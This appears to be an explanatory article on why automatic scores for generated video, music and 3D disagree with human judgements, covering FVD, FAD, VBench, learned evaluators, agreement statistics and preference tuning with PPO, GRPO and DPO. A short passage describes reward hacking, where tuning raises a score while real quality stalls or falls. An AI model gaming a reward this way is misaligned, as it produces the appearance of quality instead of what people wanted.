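# Why automatic scores for generated video, music and 3D objects disagree with people, and what this means for tuning on preferences

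## How video, music and 3D generators are scored and tuned

Video, music and 3D generators are neural networks that turn a text prompt into a clip, a recording or a shape. Their developers use automatic scores to compare, select and increasingly train them. *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied VBench, a widely used set of automatic scores for video, to two videos generated from the prompt "baby waking up". The video in which the baby wakes and stretches got an action score of 0, while the one in which the baby stays asleep got 1.

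Developers need scores because training does not supply a measure of quality. A generator learns to reconstruct existing works or to make them more probable. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that success at this often does not correspond to perceived quality, faithfulness to the prompt's meaning or physical plausibility. Human judgement remains the reference standard for finished outputs, but it is slow and expensive, so software does most of the scoring. A metric applies a fixed formula, usually to features from a pretrained network, and uses no human ratings. An evaluator is a model trained on human ratings or comparisons, or a general-purpose model prompted to judge outputs.

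### Four kinds of score

Some metrics compare a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A pretrained network converts each clip into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that clips with similar content have similar embeddings. The Fréchet distance measures how far apart the two sets are, using the mean and covariance of each set's embeddings. It is called FVD for video and FAD for audio, and a smaller distance means a closer resemblance. Because it scores whole sets, it cannot be used to judge which of two clips is better.

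FVD also ignores the prompt. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that shuffling the prompts among a thousand generated videos leaves the FVD unchanged. For music, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that FAD tracks listeners' preferences only weakly. It adds that FAD depends on the embedding network, the reference recordings and the number of clips, and tends to be too high when there are few clips. FADs from papers that made different choices on these points can't be compared.

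Text-match scores measure how closely a single output matches its prompt. CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions, maps pictures and sentences to embeddings in the same space, and CLAP does the same for audio and text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP takes still images, so people usually average over a video's frames.

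The differences between generators on such a scale can be tiny. *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) measured text match with a newer embedding model that accepts video, and the averages of six generators over 50 prompts all fell between 0.468 and 0.500. People who compared videos from the same generators easily told the best generators from the worst.

Some scores measure a single attribute of a video, such as whether the subject keeps its appearance, how much moves, or whether a named action occurs. VBench collects many of these. It checks the subject's consistency by comparing frames' embeddings from DINO, an image network. It measures motion with RAFT, which estimates how each pixel moves from one frame to the next, and detects actions with a classifier. VBench gives each clip one score per attribute, sometimes using the name of the object or action to look for, and combines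 the scores in a weighted average.

The sleeping baby passed because the classifier checks whether the frames resemble the named action, and a photographic baby in a bed can resemble it without waking. The baby that did wake was an animation, drawn by a program that a coding model had written, and it looked little like the footage used to train such classifiers. Animations may be an unfair test, since VBench's developers had checked their scores on ordinary generated video, but VBench also makes mistakes on that kind of video. The sleeping baby came from the video generator MiniMax-H3, and VBench accepted 75% of the MiniMax-H3 videos that Zhu and colleagues' human annotators had marked as failures.

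Combining attribute scores into a total does not necessarily make the ranking match people's. When Inbasekar and colleagues ran VBench on their six generators, the total put Hunyuan v1.5 second and Kling v2.6 Pro fourth, while people put Hunyuan fifth and Kling second. People's third, fourth and fifth places were too close to separate statistically, so Hunyuan's exact position means little, but Kling's lead over it was clear. The test covered only six generators and only the seven attributes that VBench's software can compute on outside videos.

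An evaluator takes one output, often with its prompt, and returns one or more scores, which it learns to give directly from human judgements. Li and colleagues describe VideoReward, which was trained on a large set of human annotations and scores a video separately for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) discusses SongEval, which covers qualities including a song's structure and memorability, and Audiobox-aesthetics, which predicts listeners' aesthetic judgements.

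A general vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge generated videos without special training. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the prompt and eight frames from each video and asked it whether the video fulfilled the request. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.7% of videos, compared with 71.6% for VBench. The 92.7% somewhat overstates the model's ability, because most of the videos did fulfil the request and accepting every video would have matched people's verdicts on 88.6%. Sol also accepted 37.5% of the MiniMax-H3 videos that failed to fulfil the request.

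### Ratings, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

People judge outputs in two main ways. In a rating, a person scores one output on a scale, often from 1 to 5, either overall or for one property. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt.

Some comparison protocols allow ties. In *Reg-DPO* (2025), annotators label video A as good, same or bad relative to video B, and A's score is the number of "good" and "same" labels divided by the number of "same" and "bad" labels. A score above 1 means that A is ahead. With 50 good, 20 same and 30 bad, A scores 70/50, or 1.4. Inbasekar and colleagues did not allow ties. Their seven annotators made 2,696 forced choices over 750 pairs of videos and recorded how sure they were.

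Unlike a comparison, a rating shows whether the better of two outputs is any good. But people use scales differently. In the *WorldJen* study, one annotator called the winner "much better" in 5.2% of comparisons and another did so in 62.6%, a gap that reflects their habits with labels more than the videos. Asking annotators only to pick a winner avoids this problem.

Choices between pairs still have to become a ranking, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>* and takes the chance that A beats B to be a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

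$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of one half. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. In the *WorldJen* study, Google's Veo 3.1 Fast scored +0.66 and the small open model Wan 2.1 1.3B scored −0.83. The difference is 1.49, so the fitted model predicts that Veo wins about 82% of comparisons between them. Kling v2.6 Pro scored +0.41, which is 0.25 below Veo, so Veo's predicted share of wins against it is only about 56%.

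The formula places everything on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A prediction of 56% can also mean either that everyone is nearly indifferent or that people are split into two camps with firm and opposite tastes.

### How a score enters tuning

The study just described used the formula to compare generators, but it also works for single outputs, so developers can use it to train an evaluator. They have a network score the winner and the loser of a human comparison, then adjust the network until the formula gives the winner a high chance of winning. Developers call the evaluator a reward model when they use its score as the objective for tuning a generator.

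In the classic procedure, the generator repeatedly produces outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the generator's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty discourages large departures from the original generator. MusicRL, a music system that Herremans and Roy review, used this procedure with roughly 300,000 human comparisons, and listeners preferred its music to that of MusicLM, the generator it started from.

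The procedure is harder to apply to video. Most current video generators begin with random noise and remove it over dozens of steps, but the reward model scores only the finished clip, so training has to use that single score to adjust every step. Li and colleagues find the full PPO procedure relatively uncommon in video for this reason.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a simpler algorithm for the same loop. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on adapting it to generators of video, audio and 3D as well as images. PPO ordinarily needs a second network to estimate the expected reward for a prompt. GRPO instead has the generator make a group of outputs for the same prompt, and calculates each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four videos earn rewards of 0.2,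 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and training makes the last two more probable and the first two less so. The advantages don't change if the reward model overrates all four videos by the same amount, but if it overrates a particular kind of video within the group, training pushes the generator towards that kind. Many generators follow a fixed path from a given starting noise to the output, which leaves reinforcement learning nothing to explore along the way. Flow-GRPO, the first successful adaptation to image generation, therefore adds randomness to the steps.

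Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a generator without a reward model. It takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. Generators that work by removing noise cannot readily compute the probability of an output. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain the usual substitute, Diffusion-DPO, which compares how accurately the network removes noise from the preferred and rejected outputs.

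Tuning without a reward model can still depend on an automatic score, because something has to decide which output in each pair is better. People can make that choice, but in VideoDPO, one of the systems that Li and colleagues cover, a formula combining visual quality and text match ranks several generated videos per prompt, and the winners and losers are taken from that ranking. Any error in the formula therefore enters the training data.

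The simplest method, best-of-N selection, leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes N outputs for a prompt, and the one with the highest score is kept. A score used this way is called a verifier. Each output delivered takes N times the computation. *FIRM-Video* (2026) used its evaluator, also called FIRM-Video, to pick the best of eight videos from each of three generators, and these picks had higher VBench totals than those of competing evaluators. VBench is also an automatic score, so the result doesn't show whether viewers would have made the same picks.

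All of these methods produce more of whatever the score rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises during optimisation but the quality people want stays flat or falls. Li and colleagues give exaggerated motion and over-smoothed movement as typical symptoms in video.

### Why no exact check exists for these media

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that to serve as a training signal, a check must track the truth, take much less work than producing the answer, and stay accurate when a generator optimises against it. According to the paper, such checks exist today only where formal rules determine what is correct, as in proofs, program execution and games. Elsewhere, human raters, reward models and AI judges are used instead, and the paper argues that all of these substitutes fail under enough optimisation.

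In image generation, *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) treats the composition of several objects and the spelling of rendered text as verifiable rewards, and leaves image quality and preference to learned models. Even these verifiable rewards depend on a recognition network, which can be wrong. Among the videos that Zhu and colleagues collected, an animation with an airplane correctly placed to the left of a train got a spatial score of zero, while a MiniMax-H3 video of a train with no airplane got a high one.

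Generated music often can't be checked against a single fact. "Upbeat workout music", an example Herremans and Roy take from the MusicRL work, fits both a retro guitar solo and techno, and which is better depends on who is listening and for what purpose. Software can test whether a piece follows conventions of harmony and rhythm, but a piece can follow them all and still bore listeners.

Video and music are also hard to score because they unfold over time. Li and colleagues observe that small errors in single frames can accumulate into faults that a short excerpt does not reveal, such as a face that drifts into a different face or an object that passes behind a pillar and never reappears. No still frame shows these faults either. How an evaluator samples a video therefore determines what it can detect, and Inbasekar and colleagues had to sample in several ways, including 32 frames spread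 over the clip for its overall content and about 12 from its first two seconds for flicker and physics. Music has the same problem over a wider range of timescales, from rhythms lasting fractions of a second to a form that takes minutes to develop, so a thirty-second excerpt can sound excellent even if the full song never reaches its chorus.

Adding sound to video creates more possible mismatches. For video with a soundtrack, *AVBench* (2026) scores how well the audio matches the text, how well the video matches the text, and how well the audio and video match each other. A clip's audio and video can both match the text and still be out of sync, as when a door slams on screen half a second before the bang.

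A single picture of a 3D object shows only one side, so a chair can look flawless from the front and have no back legs. In *3DCodeFactory* (2026), a software agent rotates the scene, zooms and moves the camera to collect four complementary sets of views before a visual judge scores it.

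## Measuring whether a score agrees with people

Because no exact check is available, developers test a score by collecting human judgements of some outputs and calculating how closely the score follows them. The results are easy to misread, because the measured agreement for the same score on the same videos can be either 0.27 or 0.9. It depends on whether researchers compare generators or single outputs, how many generators they include, how much those generators differ in quality, and how they handle ties.

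### Rank correlations and pairwise accuracy

Most studies compare orders, because a score between 0 and 1 and a rating from 1 to 5 share no unit. Spearman's ρ replaces both sets of values with ranks. For *n* items without ties, where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between item *i*'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1 and unrelated orders give values around 0.

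For *STREAM* (Kim, Kim and Yoo, 2024), 81 people rated the realism of videos from five generators. FVD ranked people's first choice third, their second choice first and their third choice second, and matched their ranking for the last two. The rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

Kendall's τ counts pairs instead. If the score and people put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, τ is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*). Five generators make ten pairs, and FVD reversed two of them, so τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. τ is often smaller than ρ on the same data, as it is here, so a ρ from one paper and a τ from another aren't comparable.

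Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order, here 80%. Kendall's τ is that share minus the share of reversed pairs. Without ties, an accuracy of *A* means that 1 − *A* of the pairs are reversed, so τ = 2*A* − 1 and *A* = (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80% are therefore the same result, although 80% sounds better. Guessing gives a τ of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

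### Seven music generators

*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) presents MusicPrefs, a dataset of listeners' choices, and uses it to test FAD and a new metric, MAD. Both metrics measure how far generated music lies from reference music. Seven open generators produced clips for about 2,600 instrumental prompts, and crowdworkers compared 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each of the 21 pairings of generators.

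Both clips in a pair came from the same prompt. The researchers did not show listeners the prompt, because neither FAD nor MAD uses it and they did not want a clip's match with it to influence the judgements. Listeners chose separately which clip had higher fidelity (how clear the audio sounds) and which had higher musicality (how much it resembles a well-composed piece). They could call a tie on either question. The researchers discarded the ties, which made up 25% of the fidelity judgements and 19% of the musicality judgements, then pooled the remaining choices and fitted a Bradley-Terry model.

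| Generator | Listeners' score | Listeners' rank | FAD rank | MAD rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen large | 24.24 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| MusicGen medium | 17.28 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| MusicGen small | 14.11 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| MusicLDM | 12.17 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 11.41 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AudioLDM2 | 10.83 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Riffusion v1 | 9.97 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

FAD ranked each of the three MusicGen models below each of the next three generators, so it reversed nine of the 21 pairs. Its τ is (12 − 9)/21, or 0.14, and its pairwise accuracy is 57%. MAD reversed four pairs, so its τ is (17 − 4)/21, or 0.62, and its accuracy is 81%.

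Each metric's reversals have a common cause. FAD ranked the MusicGen models in the same order as listeners did, and also the other four models, so all nine of its reversals come from underrating the MusicGen family relative to the others. All four of MAD's reversals come from overrating Stable Audio Open. Without that generator, MAD's order would match the listeners' exactly.

Seven generators can be ranked in 5,040 orders, of which 174 have four or fewer reversals. A random order would therefore do at least as well as MAD about 3.5% of the time. The reported p-value is 0.07, about twice that, because it also counts orders that disagree with people just as strongly. Huang and colleagues call this result statistically significant, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05, which would require three or fewer reversals. FAD's p-value is 0.77.

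The middle of the listeners' ranking is also uncertain. Their scores sum to 100 and appear to be strengths, meaning that a generator's predicted share of wins against another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. If so, MusicLDM would be predicted to beat Stable Audio Open only 52% of the time. If those two swapped places, MAD's τ would be 0.71, with a p-value of 0.03. If AudioLDM2 overtook Stable Audio Open instead, τ would fall to 0.52.

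The question listeners are asked matters about as much. MusicLDM ranked third for musicality but sixth for fidelity, and the two human rankings correlate at only τ = 0.52.

To measure agreement between listeners, the researchers had two more people judge 126 of the pairs. They discarded ties and counted only pairs with two or more votes left. At least two votes agreed on 88% of these pairs for musicality and 76% for fidelity. This measure is lenient because three votes split between two clips always produce a majority, so only pairs with exactly two votes left can fail. If people chose at random and ties fell independently at the observed rates, agreement would be about 79% for musicality and 75% for fidelity. The fidelity figure is therefore hardly evidence of agreement. The ranking is more reliable than this suggests, since 120 comparisons per pairing average out much of the individual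 noise.

### What four, seven or ten generators can establish

More listeners would make the human ranking more certain, but the sample would still be only seven generators. With four generators, only 24 orders are possible, so even a score that ranks them exactly as listeners do has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

*AVBench* tested its scores for video with sound against four experts' choices among four generators (Kling 2.6, Sora 2, Veo 3 Fast and Wan 2.6). It reports Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line, of 0.95 for the match between audio and text, 0.97 for video and text, and 0.82 for synchronisation. If four points come from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so a value of 0.82 or stronger, in either direction, would turn up 18% of the time. The synchronisation result is therefore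 only weak evidence that the score agrees with people.

Small samples also exaggerate differences between scores. *STREAM* reports a ρ of 0.9 for its own realism metric and 0.7 for FVD, but the first metric reversed one pair of generators relative to people's ranking and FVD reversed two.

Comparing ten generators supports a firmer conclusion than comparing only a few. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) compared its benchmark for robot videos with the choices of 30 participants and found a ρ of 0.96 over ten generators. A correlation that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

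Pooling videos can make a small study look larger than it is. *ReVi* (2026), which introduces a method for generating video recaps, correlated automatic scores with human ratings on 42 videos. These came from applying seven methods to the same six sources, so they are not 42 independent tests. *ReVi* states that the six sources and the pooling limit its claim.

### Ranking generators and ranking clips

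Everything so far concerns system-level agreement, which compares averages over many outputs. Clip-level agreement compares individual outputs, and researchers calculate it in more than one way. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of text generation, correlates the scores of different models' outputs within each prompt and then averages the correlations. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025), also about text, distinguishes this method from a pooled correlation, which puts the outputs for all prompts into one list.

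A score's pooled correlation with human ratings partly reflects how well it separates easy prompts from hard ones and good generators from bad ones. Computing the correlation within each prompt removes the effect of prompt difficulty, but the effect of generator quality remains if the outputs come from different generators.

A score can correlate strongly with quality across generators but not at all across clips from the same generator. Suppose that generators' average quality has a standard deviation of 1, and that each generator's clips vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that each clip's score is its generator's average quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. Across all clips, the correlation between score and quality is 0.22. Averaging 100 clips per generator reduces the noise to 0.3 and raises the correlation between averages to 0.95,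 but the correlation within any one generator is still zero because the score doesn't depend on how that generator's clips differ in quality.

Published results show the same pattern. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRAJAN, which tracks points through a video and checks how well a network trained on real motion can reconstruct their paths. The paper compares TRAJAN with people's ratings of realism, video by video and across 11 generators. *LOVE* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests about 45 scores on videos from 30 generators, each rated by 15 people. In music, *MuQ-Eval* (Zhu, Chen and Li, 2026) trains an evaluator on expert ratings of clips from 31 generators. The table gives Spearman correlations with people's ratings, and the clip-level figures are pooled.

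| Score and what people rated | Source | Clip level | System level | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAJAN, realism | Allen and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.90 | 11 |
| VideoMAE, realism | Allen and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.07 | 11 |
| NIQE, visual quality | Wang and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.84 | 30 |
| VideoLLaMA3, visual quality | Wang and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.91 | 30 |
| CogAgent, match with prompt | Wang and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.82 | 30 |
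| MuQ-Eval, musical quality | Zhu, Chen and Li | 0.84 | 0.96 | 31 |

Averaging strengthens a score's weak agreement with people but cannot create agreement where there is none. It raises TRAJAN's agreement from 0.27 to 0.90, while agreement for the score based on VideoMAE, a general video network, stays near zero.

A score that agrees better with people when ranking generators can agree less well when ranking individual videos. From this table, a developer would choose VideoLLaMA3, a general model prompted as a judge, to rank generators by visual quality, but NIQE, a hand-crafted image-quality formula, to rank individual videos.

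Noise in the human ratings accounts for part of the gap between automatic scores and human judgments. In the TRAJAN study, three people rated the realism of each video, and their ratings of the same video differed by about half as much as one person's ratings varied across the whole set, so no score could predict them perfectly. Averaging over videos reduces both this noise and the noise in the score.

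Zhu, Chen and Li likewise attribute the smaller gap in their results to averaging over about 88 clips per generator. But each of their five test sets held only about 385 clips, so each average used to calculate the 0.96 probably covered about 12 clips.

Sometimes a score correlates weakly with people's judgements because of the form it takes. *UniVocal* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 243 samples of generated speech and singing. Gemini's scores for short samples were often 0 or 1, and its scores overall had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's. The average scores still ranked the systems in the same order as people did on every part of the test.

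### Ties and the human ceiling

Suppose a score orders 60 of 100 pairs correctly, reverses 20 and ties on the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% if ties count as errors, 75% if researchers drop them and 70% if each counts as half correct. The formula linking τ to accuracy gives 75% with τ as defined above, and 70% with some other versions of τ, which divide by all pairs, including ties. An evaluator that returns whole numbers from 1 to 5 ties often, so how ties are counted can determine whether it ranks above one that returns decimal scores.

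*MIRA* (2026), a study of text-to-music generation, counts a tie in the automatic score as an error and excludes pairs that people scored equally, which removed only three of its 150 pairs. In MusicPrefs, discarding human ties removed about a fifth of the judgements, presumably the hardest ones, which makes high agreement easier for any score to reach. Forcing people to choose makes it harder. If a fifth of the pairs are true ties and people pick between them at random, even a perfect score will match only about 90% of their choices.

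Random choices of this kind lower the human ceiling, which is the rate at which people agree with one another on the same comparisons. This rate varies widely with the comparison. *IsoVRBench* (2026) built pairs of videos in which one was worse in a known way, and people agreed with the intended answer on 84% to 100% of pairs, depending on the fault. When annotators compared videos from three generators, each tuned with a different reward model, two annotations of the same pair matched only 59.4% of the time.

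Raw percentages need a correction for chance. Fleiss' κ provides one, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only 0.18 for those three generators. *SoliReward* (2025) reports lower raw agreement than *IsoVRBench*, 54.67%, for five annotators comparing pairs of videos, but a higher κ of 0.35, so its annotators agreed more after correcting for chance. These figures imply that chance alone would give about 30% agreement, so the annotators must have had more than two possible answers.

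A score can agree with a person's choices more often than another person does, because individual choices are noisy and a score can learn the common preference. If pairs of people agree 59.4% of the time on a two-way choice, a score that always gave the more popular answer could match individual choices up to about 72% of the time. The same score would match the majority vote of a large group every time. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured against individual choices or a group's majority vote.

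In *ReactionBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's reactions to video, a single rater reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.607 against the rest of the pool of raters, and a tuned model reached 0.692 in one of its two scoring modes. The model predicted this pool's average better than a typical member did, but that does not make it a better judge of video. The paper warns against calling the human figure a ceiling on human capability.

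### Mixing very good and very bad generators

A score agrees with people more easily when the generators vary widely in quality. Across all 30 generators that Wang and colleagues tested, average human ratings of visual quality ran from 27 to 65 on a 100-point scale, and VBench's aesthetic score had a system-level ρ of 0.77. Across the 12 closed generators, whose ratings ran only from 55 to 65, ρ fell to 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few generators. For DOVER, an evaluator trained on human ratings of video quality, ρ fell from 0.89 to 0.65. Much of the apparent agreement came from separating old, weak generators from recent ones, which people can do without a metric.

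A wide range of quality also raises clip-level agreement figures. MuQ-Eval's 0.84 was measured on music clips that went from near-random noise to professional quality, and Zhu, Chen and Li leave open whether their evaluator can distinguish two good generators that differ only slightly.

Agreement between people shrinks in the same way. *PHALAR* (2026), a study of musical audio representations, recalculated the results of a listening test without the real recordings. Krippendorff's α, another chance-corrected measure, fell from 0.400 to 0.274. A simple explanation is that α compares disagreement with the total spread of ratings, and removing the real recordings takes out the best clips, which narrows that spread. *PHALAR* instead attributes the drop to raters losing an anchor for calibrating their judgements, but the ratings had already been collected, so removing the recordings could not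 have changed how people judged the other clips.

### Which agreement each use needs

A score used to rank generators must agree with people at the system level, tested on generators about as close in quality as the ones being compared. It can be very noisy on single clips and still work if there are enough clips to average and its errors don't favour one family of generators, as FAD's did in MusicPrefs. Four generators are too few to show that a score ranks reliably, but a test on ten or more, including several of similar quality, can begin to show it.

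Best-of-N selection compares outputs from one generator for one prompt, so a score's ability to distinguish good generators from bad ones doesn't help. The relevant measure is agreement with people within such a group, which neither a system-level nor a pooled correlation provides. Even within a group, pairwise accuracy can mislead, because it weights all pairs equally while selection uses only the top output. For example, a score that puts the worst of eight videos first and orders the other seven correctly reverses seven of 28 pairs. Its accuracy is 75% and its τ is 0.5, but selecting its top-ranked output returns the worst video.

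Tuning also depends on how well the score agrees with people about outputs for the same prompt, since GRPO and DPO both compare such outputs. If a score chooses the winners for DPO and its pairwise accuracy on those pairs is 80%, one training pair in five pushes the generator toward the output people like less. The score must also keep agreeing with people as tuning changes the outputs, but human ratings collected before tuning cannot be used to check this on videos or songs that the generator has not yet learned to make.

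## Video: why the Fréchet distance and attribute scores overlook motion

Papers on video generation commonly report FVD (the Fréchet distance for video) or VBench scores. Clips in which almost nothing moves can score well on both. FVD relies on features that carry more information about how frames look than about how they change, and any difference between frames lowers several VBench scores.

### The formula on plain numbers

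With μ for the mean of a set of embeddings and Σ for its covariance, which records how widely the embeddings spread and in which directions, the Fréchet distance between a real set *r* and a generated set *g* is

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the means. The second compares the spreads, and Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If every embedding were a single number with standard deviation σ, the formula would shrink to

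$$\mathrm{FD} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the real values follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator whose outputs follow N(0.3,1) has the right shape and spread, and its curve overlaps the real one by 88%. Its mean is 0.3 too high, so its distance is 0.3² + 0², or 0.09. Another generator outputs only +1 and −1, in equal shares. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so its distance is 0 and it ranks ahead of the first generator, even though it never produces a value near 0, where real values are most common.

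The formula gives the true distance between two Gaussians, which are bell curves in any number of dimensions. For other distributions, it compares only the means and spreads.

### From clips to one number

*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). The calculation starts with a set of generated clips and a set of real ones, with each clip often 16 frames long. Software shrinks each clip to a square, typically 224 pixels on a side, which removes fine detail and the original proportions. The calculation also misses anything that takes longer than the clip to happen.

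A network called I3D then turns each clip into 400 numbers. Its developers trained it to recognise 400 human actions in YouTube videos, and each number is its score for one action. This training does little to preserve information that doesn't help to tell the actions apart. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of playing the saxophone, the only one of the 400 actions that involves a saxophone. The network can recognise it from the instrument, without using the musician's movements. Footage without people, such as a time-lapse of the sky, is also unlike most of I3D's training videos.

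Next, the software fits a Gaussian to each set by calculating the mean of each of the 400 numbers and their covariance matrix, which has 80,200 distinct entries. The comparison uses only these statistics, not the individual clips, so any two sets with the same mean and covariance count as identical, however differently their clips are distributed, as with the generator that outputs only +1 and −1.

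The formula reduces the two summaries to one number, so a developer can't tell from a bad score whether the frames, the movement or the variety of the clips was at fault. It also can't score a single clip, because one clip has no spread. The covariance term would be the same for every clip, so the best score would go to the clip closest to the average real one, which may not be good.

### Agreement with people in 2018

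Unterthiner and colleagues had good evidence for their metric, FVD. They trained four kinds of generator on videos of a robot arm pushing objects, and obtained more than 3,000 versions by varying the settings and saving checkpoints during training. For one test they picked ten versions whose FVDs covered a wide range. Raters watched videos from two versions and said which looked better, or that they could not tell. FVD agreed with the raters 71.9% of the time. SSIM and PSNR, two older metrics that compare each generated frame with the corresponding real one, agreed with them 61.8% and 54.1% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other 83.3% of the time, about 11 points more than FVD agreed with raters.

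The researchers also damaged real videos by swapping frames or splicing different videos together, and FVD detected this damage better than a version that used features of still images.

Other results in the same paper were less favourable to FVD. When the ten versions all had practically the same FVD, two raters still agreed 79.3% of the time, which suggests that people saw differences that FVD missed. When the FVD of two versions differed by less than 50 points, raters' agreement with FVD was close to chance. The main result came from versions that were trained on one kind of footage and varied widely in quality, which makes it easier for FVD and raters to agree.

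### Flickering and frozen clips

Generated videos rarely contain swapped frames or pieces of unrelated videos, so Ge and colleagues tested FVD with damage that looks more like a generator's mistakes. They made two warped copies of the same real videos. In one, they warped every frame in the same way, so objects looked bent but moved steadily. In the other, they warped each frame differently and slightly less, so the picture wobbled. They expected most people to find the steady copy closer to the originals, but FVD was slightly better for the flickering copy (310.52) than for the steady one (317.10). A gap of under seven points is far too small to mean much by the 2018 standard. But the severe flicker should have made FVD much worse for the flickering copy, and slightly weaker warping was enough to cancel that effect.

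In a larger test, they distorted both copies equally strongly and used FID, the still-image version of the Fréchet distance, to check that individual frames were about equally bad. FVD responded weakly and unevenly to added flicker, rising by 14% to 36% on five video datasets but by less than 4% on a sixth, which consists of faces.

They also removed motion altogether. They generated 16,384 clips with each of several early video generators, froze every clip at its first frame, and used an optimisation procedure to select 2,048 frozen clips with a low FVD. The table shows four of their ten combinations of generator and footage.

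| Generator and footage | Moving clips | Frozen clips | Selected frozen clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGAN, skies | 157 | 231 | 116 |
| TATS, skies | 126 | 280 | 126 |
| PVDM, skies | 60 | 183 | 95 |
| DIGAN, human actions | 562 | 1,303 | 716 |

For DIGAN's skies, a set of frozen clips got a better FVD than the generator's moving clips. This was the only clear case among the ten, though TATS's skies came out about equal. The comparison favored the frozen clips because they were selected, while the moving ones were a random sample. Without selection, freezing always made FVD worse, by a factor of between 1.5 and 6. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can make up for a complete lack of motion, at least in footage of skies, by choosing better-looking frames, but not that FVD ignores motion.

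A similar error occurred without any selection. The generator StyleGAN-V produces natural movement in 128-frame videos of skies. When Ge and colleagues replaced the part that controls its motion with an LSTM, an older type of network, the movement degraded into repeating patterns, yet FVD improved from 190.8 to 172.7. On 16-frame clips, FVD ranked the two versions correctly, with 120.1 for the original and 136.7 for the LSTM version.

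### The Gaussian assumption and the number of clips

In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that I3D's embeddings are Gaussian. They collected 48,501 clips from 11 video datasets and ran three standard statistical tests, and all three firmly rejected the assumption. But with this many clips, such tests reject it even when the embeddings are close to Gaussian, so the result doesn't show how inaccurate FVD is. The embeddings of two newer networks also failed the tests, including those of the network that Luo and colleagues used to build their replacement for FVD.

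Their other two findings matter more in practice. When they blurred real test clips slightly, by an amount that varied from frame to frame, FVD fell from 69.0 to 68.1, as if the clips had improved. It rose only with stronger blur. FVD also needs a lot of clips. On UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, it took 4,350 clips to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000. The number needed is probably higher, because FVD tends to keep falling as clips are added and may not have settled even at 5,000. The original human study estimated the distribution of real videos from only 256 clips, fewer than the 400 dimensions, so the estimated covariance has no spread in some directions.

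The replacement, JEDi, changes both the features and the formula. The features come from V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of a video and then trained further on footage of hand movements. The formula, maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar clips are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets, and it doesn't assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. On UCF-101, the JEDi score stabilized after 700 clips, and the slight blur more than doubled it.

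The features probably matter more than the formula. When Unterthiner and colleagues kept the I3D features but replaced the Fréchet distance with maximum mean discrepancy, the score agreed with raters 69.4% of the time, slightly less often than FVD. Luo and colleagues also find that changing the features affects the results more than changing the formula.

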